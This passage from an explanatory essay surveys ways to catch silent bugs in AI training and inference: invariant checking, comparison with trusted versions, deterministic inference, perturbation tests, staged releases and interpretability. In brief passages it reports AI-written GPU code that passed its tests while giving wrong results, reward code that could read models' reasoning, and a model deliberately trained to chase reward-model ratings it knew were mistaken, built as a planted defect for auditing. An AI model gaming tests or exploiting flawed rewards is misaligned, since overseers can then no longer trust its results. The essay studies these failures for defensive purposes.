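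Supporters answer that AI will make formal methods much more powerful, and that the threats will justify the effort. They can also point to cases where nothing has to be proved about the network itself. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but thinks the approach could extend further. The speaker also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as countries ban the sale of drugs without them.

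The critics have the stronger case about systems that act freely in the open world. Better AI mathematicians would make proofs easier to produce, but they wouldn't supply the missing facts about biology. The addition example works because people can define correct addition in one line and a short program can do it. Neither is true of recognising a bruised apple. The supporters' case is better for narrow systems in controlled surroundings. An engineer can write down the limits of a robot arm's movement and prove that a simple controller enforces them, whatever the network outputs.

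### Proving the code around the network

Proof looks most promising for the conventional software that trains and runs networks, because its specifications are often short and exact. A compiler must preserve the results of the program it translates. An operation that finds the largest number in a list must return that number. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, not on every later turn. Software broke all three rules in ways that ordinary testing missed. A proof would have covered rare batch sizes and idle sessions as well as common cases.

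Researchers have started to apply mathematical proof to chip programs, and the LARK project's proofs exposed a data race in llm.c. *Formal Verification is Overrated* favours using AI to develop formally verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety and that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Verified infrastructure would narrow the implementation gap and could also make proofs about networks more useful. Suppose engineers prove that the deployed code computes every score to within 0.0001 of its ideal value. The difference between two scores can then be off by at most 0.0002, so a certificate with a margin larger than that still holds on the real machine.

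Such a proof needs an accurate description of the chip, including the undocumented rounding in Nvidia's matrix units. It also assumes that the chip works, so it cannot rule out silent data corruption. The other two gaps would remain. A perfectly verified inference engine would run the apple sorter's network exactly as trained, and the network would still pass bruised fruit under the white lamps.

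## What finds these defects in practice?

People have often found these defects by luck or through complaints. BLOOM's engineers noticed the drifting copies while investigating another error, and users noticed the Claude bugs before Anthropic's tests detected them. Engineers can also look for such defects deliberately, but no single method suits every defect. The table compares the methods, mostly using cases from earlier sections.

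| Method | Could catch | Could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rules during training | BLOOM's copies drifting apart | A gradient that is equally wrong on every chip | Some false alarms |
| Comparing with a trusted version | That wrong gradient | A mistake in both versions | Matching up the parts of two programs |
| Making runs repeat exactly | A chip that miscalculates | A wrong formula, which gives the same wrong result every time | Speed |
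| Changing something that should not matter | Reward code that can see a model's reasoning | Anything testers don't think to change | Extra runs |
| AI code review | Claude Code clearing its reasoning on every turn | Weaknesses in the weights | False alarms |
| Releasing in stages | Faults that only users' habits trigger | Very rare failures | Some users get the faulty version |
| Looking inside the network | The apple sorter's reliance on yellow light | Bugs in the surrounding code | Experts' time |

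### Rules learned from healthy runs

TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, checks rules called training invariants while a model trains. Training software changes too quickly for developers to keep handwritten rules up to date, so TrainCheck learns them from short runs that people believe are correct, such as a software library's official examples.

It records which library functions run and how the weights change. It then generates candidate rules by filling in five templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "these functions always run in this order", and checks each rule against the records.

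Many useful rules hold only under certain conditions. In a run like BLOOM's, the GPUs hold identical copies of the LayerNorm weights but different slices of most other layers. The rule "weights are equal on all GPUs" failed in 38 examples for every one where it held, so a program that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead looks for a condition that separates the examples where a rule holds from those where it fails. Here the software had labelled each weight as sliced or unsliced, so the rule became "unsliced weights must be equal on all GPUs". If TrainCheck can't find such a condition, it drops the rule.

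TrainCheck learned this rule from a run on just two GPUs. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced BLOOM's bug, the faulty clipping began in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

A check on the weights can catch errors from many sources, which is important because the sources vary so much. Of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, 64% came from users' own code and frameworks, 12% each from mathematical routines and hardware, and 8% from compilers. (These are errors that somebody managed to explain, so the shares may differ among those that nobody has.)

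The test of TrainCheck used 20 reproduced real errors, six of them from the study. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one training step of the fault. Conventional alarms, which monitor for unusual loss, accuracy or gradient size, together caught two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning entirely. Tools that check array dimensions caught one. According to *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026), developers still rely on the kind of coarse, noisy signals that conventional alarms monitor.

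One of the 18 errors affected Pixtral, a model that takes images and text as input. Its input software passed on the first item of each batch and discarded the rest. TrainCheck had inferred from another model's official example that the number of items coming out should equal the number going in.

TrainCheck tracks the model and its optimiser, but not ordinary variables such as a step count. It missed a miscalculated step count that stopped a run early, and a fault in the code that saves the model.

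Jiang and colleagues also used TrainCheck on unsolved problems that users had reported, and traced six to new bugs, three of which developers have since fixed. In one, a programmer had given the optimiser a list of the model's weights, and a later step replaced those weights with new ones. The optimiser kept updating the old weights, so the model learned nothing. Users had already noticed the problem in all six cases, so these results show that TrainCheck can help explain a bug but are weaker evidence that it would find one nobody suspected.

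On programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. The rate can be much higher when the programs differ. In the case of the replaced weights, the rules came from a very different type of network, and only 52 of 100 warnings were genuine. The false warnings were easy to dismiss, since many concerned ReLU operations that the model didn't use.

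Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, but six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so someone has to choose which to check. TrainCheck also can't monitor what happens inside compiled code. Li and colleagues point out that most research on silent bugs has neglected compilers. If the example run has a hidden bug, TrainCheck may infer a rule that treats the buggy behavior as correct.

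### Comparing with a trusted version

Programmers are less likely to make mistakes in a program for one chip than in one that divides the work among many. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks distributed training against a single-chip run. The tool takes a small version of the model and runs a training step on one chip and again on several, with the same starting weights and data. It then compares the results of every layer, including the gradients.

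The results will never match exactly, because the two programs add numbers in different orders. To find how much difference is normal, TTrace runs the single-chip program a second time with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. Suppose a change of 0.4% in the input moves one layer's output by 0.6%. Rounding could then explain a 0.5% difference between the two programs at that layer, but a 40% difference probably means there is a bug. The two bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues measured closely produced errors about a hundred times the size of a rounding error.

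This works because a well-behaved network doesn't magnify small changes very much. Under some assumptions, the rounding error in a layer's output provably grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers before it. In experiments with up to 128 layers, the error stayed small enough to distinguish from the effects of a bug.

An error in one layer also makes the results of later layers wrong. To find the source, TTrace can feed each layer the same correct inputs in both programs, so that only the faulty layer's output differs between them.

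TTrace detected all 11 known bugs it was tested on in Nvidia's training software. When run on the latest releases with many combinations of settings, it also found three new bugs, which Nvidia confirmed. Unlike TrainCheck's six, which came from users' complaints, these came from a systematic search. TTrace detected one of the known bugs in 54 seconds. The usual method, training both versions until their losses differ by 3%, took 6 hours and 40 minutes.

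Comparing two programs over one step on a small model misses bugs that appear only at full scale and bugs that take longer to appear, like the clipping fault that began in the second step of the BLOOM reproduction. It also misses a wrong loss function if both programs use it, because their results will still agree.

*Ekka* applies a similar method to inference engines. It compares a fast engine such as vLLM with Transformers, Hugging Face's slower and simpler library. The two programs divide a model into different parts, and one may do in a single operation what the other does in three. Ekka therefore uses a language model to match the corresponding parts and write code that lines up their outputs.

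To allow for rounding, Ekka also runs the trusted library at full precision and calculates the ratio

R = ‖engine − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

where "exact" is the full-precision result, "engine" and "reference" are the lower-precision results of the two programs, and the double bars measure the overall size of a difference. Suppose the exact result is 1, the reference gives 1.004 and the engine gives 0.995. R is then 0.005/0.004, or 1.25, so the engine's error is of an ordinary size. If the engine gives 1.02, R is 5. Ekka treats anything above 1.5 as suspicious and looks for the first part after which R stays high. In the tests, almost all correct parts stayed below 1.5, while faulty parts ranged from about 3 to more than 1,000.

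A bug in the vLLM engine lowered Gemma 3's score on a benchmark by nearly 30%. Some of the model's layers should attend only to recent text, but vLLM applied this limit to every layer. When asked to add up a sandwich order, the model began correctly, then lost track of the prices and gave a total of $100, where the reference gave $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

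The Ekka paper studied 70 resolved issues and built a benchmark of 17 bugs, 12 from the study and five newer ones. Ekka identified the faulty part in 80% of single attempts and in 88% of cases within five attempts. An attempt counted as correct if the true cause was among the three suspects Ekka named. On single attempts, Ekka did 28% and 34% better than two general coding agents using the same language model. A diagnosis cost about $30.

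These figures cover only bugs that the researchers could reproduce, and the researchers had to leave out many that needed other chips or larger models. Ekka also diagnosed four open issues, which developers confirmed, but users had already reported them. Ekka is poorly suited to diagnosing faulty chips and errors in how an engine schedules its work, so it would probably not have helped with Anthropic's misrouted requests.

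About 19% of the 70 issues came from rounding alone. In one, an engine added up a long list in BF16, and the small rounding errors accumulated until the results were noticeably wrong. An engineer who dismisses every difference that rounding can explain would miss these cases.

Running the same code on a CPU and a GPU and comparing the results takes less effort. But *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* warns that general checks like this catch only numerical discrepancies and miss other silent bugs.

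### Making runs repeat exactly

TTrace and Ekka have to estimate how much difference is normal. Engineers can avoid that estimate by making the normal difference zero, so that even one changed digit indicates a problem.

A language model's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the load affects how the chip groups its additions, and the grouping affects rounding. To add 1,000 numbers, a lightly loaded chip might split them into four parts of 250, while a busy one might add them all in one go. Thinking Machines kept the size of the parts constant. With parts of 256, the chip always uses three full parts and a last one of 232, whatever other requests it is handling, so the rounding is the same every time. This is called batch-invariant computation.

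Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Fixing the order leaves the chip fewer ways to save time. In a separate speed test, Thinking Machines' code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another popular engine, and recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* found that on a shared server, one user's request for repeatable answers could force the whole batch onto slower code and cut its output by 56%.

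The slowdown has shrunk since then. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that many fast routines are batch-invariant on their own, but engines switch between routines as the load changes, and two routines can round differently. Detent fixes the choice of routine in advance for each type of workload. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal engines, while the engines' own repeatable modes took at least 67% longer and sometimes ten times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model whose developers built batch-invariant routines into both training and inference and reported minimal overhead.

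If an engineer changes the serving code of a repeatable engine and some answers come out differently, the code change must have caused every difference, and the engineer can rerun any of those answers to find out how. On an ordinary engine, the load could also have caused the differences. Xin and colleagues changed only the load in SGLang, and 33 of 1,319 answers to maths problems came out differently. DeepSeek's developers give a similar reason for making training repeatable, which is that they can replay a run to look for the cause when the loss suddenly jumps.

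Programmers often respond to a failing numerical test by raising its tolerance. Thinking Machines argues against this, and the AI-written GPU code that passed its tests despite producing wrong results supports the argument. But repeatable results can still be wrong, and they repeat only under fixed conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists these conditions as the chip type, the software versions, the number format and how the model is split among chips.

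### Changing what should not matter

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know that two answers should be the same. Perturbation tests change something that shouldn't affect the result, then check whether the result stays the same.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang in this way. They changed the other requests in the batch, the size of the pieces in which the engine reads a prompt, and whether it could reuse stored results from an earlier request. They also compared the engine's results when generating text one token at a time with its results when reading the same text as a prompt.

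With the model Llama 3.1 8B, one SGLang set-up passed all 296 comparisons between batches but only 3 of 384 between generating text and reading it. A tester who varied only the batch would have concluded that the set-up was perfectly repeatable. With Gemma 3 4B, each of the four set-ups failed some comparisons in every category. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because an engine may guarantee the same result for every batch size without guaranteeing the other kinds of repeatability. They also built an engine with a mathematical proof of repeatability, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons.

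The same approach could have exposed the error that let reward code see Claude's reasoning. A test for it might have three steps:

1. Score a finished piece of work several times without changing anything, to learn how much the score varies by itself.
2. Replace the reasoning with a plan to cheat, leave the finished work alone, and score it again.
3. Repeat this for every type of task used in training.

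If the score changes by more than its usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. If the score doesn't change, the reasoning may still be reaching the grader without affecting the score. A more direct test is to put an invented word in the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives.

Testing every type of task matters more than running many tests. A random sample can easily miss a rare fault, but if the fault affects every episode of one rare task, a single test of that task will find it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. It used a new automated system to discover the mistake, which had affected several released models.

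Perturbation tests can also find learned weaknesses. The apple sorter's developers could have digitally tinted their test photographs and checked whether the labels changed. But they would first have had to suspect that lighting might matter, and in that case they might have photographed the apples under several lamps from the start.

### Can an AI reviewer find the bug first?

Human and automated reviewers at Anthropic approved the change that made Claude Code lose its reasoning after an idle hour. During the investigation, the company reran its AI code reviewer on the change and included the other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

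The result shows that the bug could be found from the code alone, without waiting for a session to go idle. It also suggests that AI reviewers are improving, since the older model failed. But this was one bug, and Anthropic didn't say how many times each model tried.

The people who ran the test also knew which change was faulty and which other code was relevant. In everyday use, a reviewer has to find the faulty change among many harmless ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and a reviewer catches 4 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless changes. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about 1 warning in 13 is real, and busy programmers may start to ignore the warnings. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for this test. A fairer trial would mix many old changes, faulty and harmless, and count both the bugs found and the false alarms.

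### Releasing in stages

Some faults will get past every check, so developers also try to limit the damage. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Engineers compare it with the old version and release it to more users if it does no worse.

A canary release can detect moderate problems quickly. Suppose the old version fails on 30% of tasks, and the new one handles 10,000 tasks in its first day. Chance alone typically moves the new version's failure rate by about half a percentage point, so a rise to 32% would stand out but a rise to 30.3% would not. Engineers also need a way to recognise failures. Users seldom report them, so engineers may have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often people repeat a request or undo an edit.

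The trial also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault. A one-hour trial of Claude Code could not have revealed a bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Waymo released the software behind its school-bus violations about a month before the first known violation, so a few weeks of limited use were apparently not enough to reveal the defect.

After the 2026 problems, Anthropic said it would use gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for some time before it is released more widely, for any change that might make Claude less capable. This should help with deliberate trade-offs like the lower default effort, but it might not have covered the idle-session change, which its designers expected only to save time and money. A rule that depends on engineers' judgement of which changes are risky will miss the ones they wrongly consider safe.

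User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, as they did for Claude Code, especially if the reports include an example that engineers can reproduce. Once engineers suspect a version, they can restore the previous one, called a rollback, without understanding the bug. In 2025, Anthropic rolled back its token-selection code on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault there. Rolling back a training error takes more work, because engineers have to return to weights saved before the error began and repeat all the training since then. A developer who has published a model's weights also can't take back the copies that others have downloaded.

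For cars, the equivalent is a recall, which may only involve a software update. The company must describe the defect to the regulator, so outsiders can check whether the repair worked, as NHTSA is doing with Waymo's school-bus repair.

### Looking inside the network

TTrace and Ekka only compare the numbers inside a model with other numbers, whereas interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers represent. If researchers could interpret a network reliably, they might notice, before anyone changes the lamps, that the apple sorter uses the colour of the light.

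One neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which has long been an obstacle to debugging. If each neuron had one clear job, debugging would be easier because researchers could start from the neurons. But knowing what each neuron does is not enough to know what the network will do. Suppose a decision depends on ten neurons, and each has a 90% chance of being understandable, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are understandable is then only about 35%. Even if they all are, a defect may lie in how the network combines them. The apple sorter went wrong because of the weight that training gave to the neuron that detects yellow light, although that neuron and the one that detects brown patches are each harmless on their own.

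Researchers have also tested interpretability tools on planted defects. In one experiment, they trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were mistaken. Other researchers then investigated it by looking inside the network, searching its training data and trying to provoke the behaviour. Such experiments are useful because the people who planted the defect know the right answer, but the investigators know that there may be something to find.

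People found the major failures in the earlier sections by reading outputs, investigating other errors or listening to users, not by understanding what a network's neurons were doing. The closest to an exception is Land and Bartolo's search for under-trained tokens, which exposed defects that ordinary test questions would almost never have triggered. They didn't need to understand the network because they knew what an untrained weight looks like. Nobody has a comparable description of how most other learned weaknesses appear in the weights.
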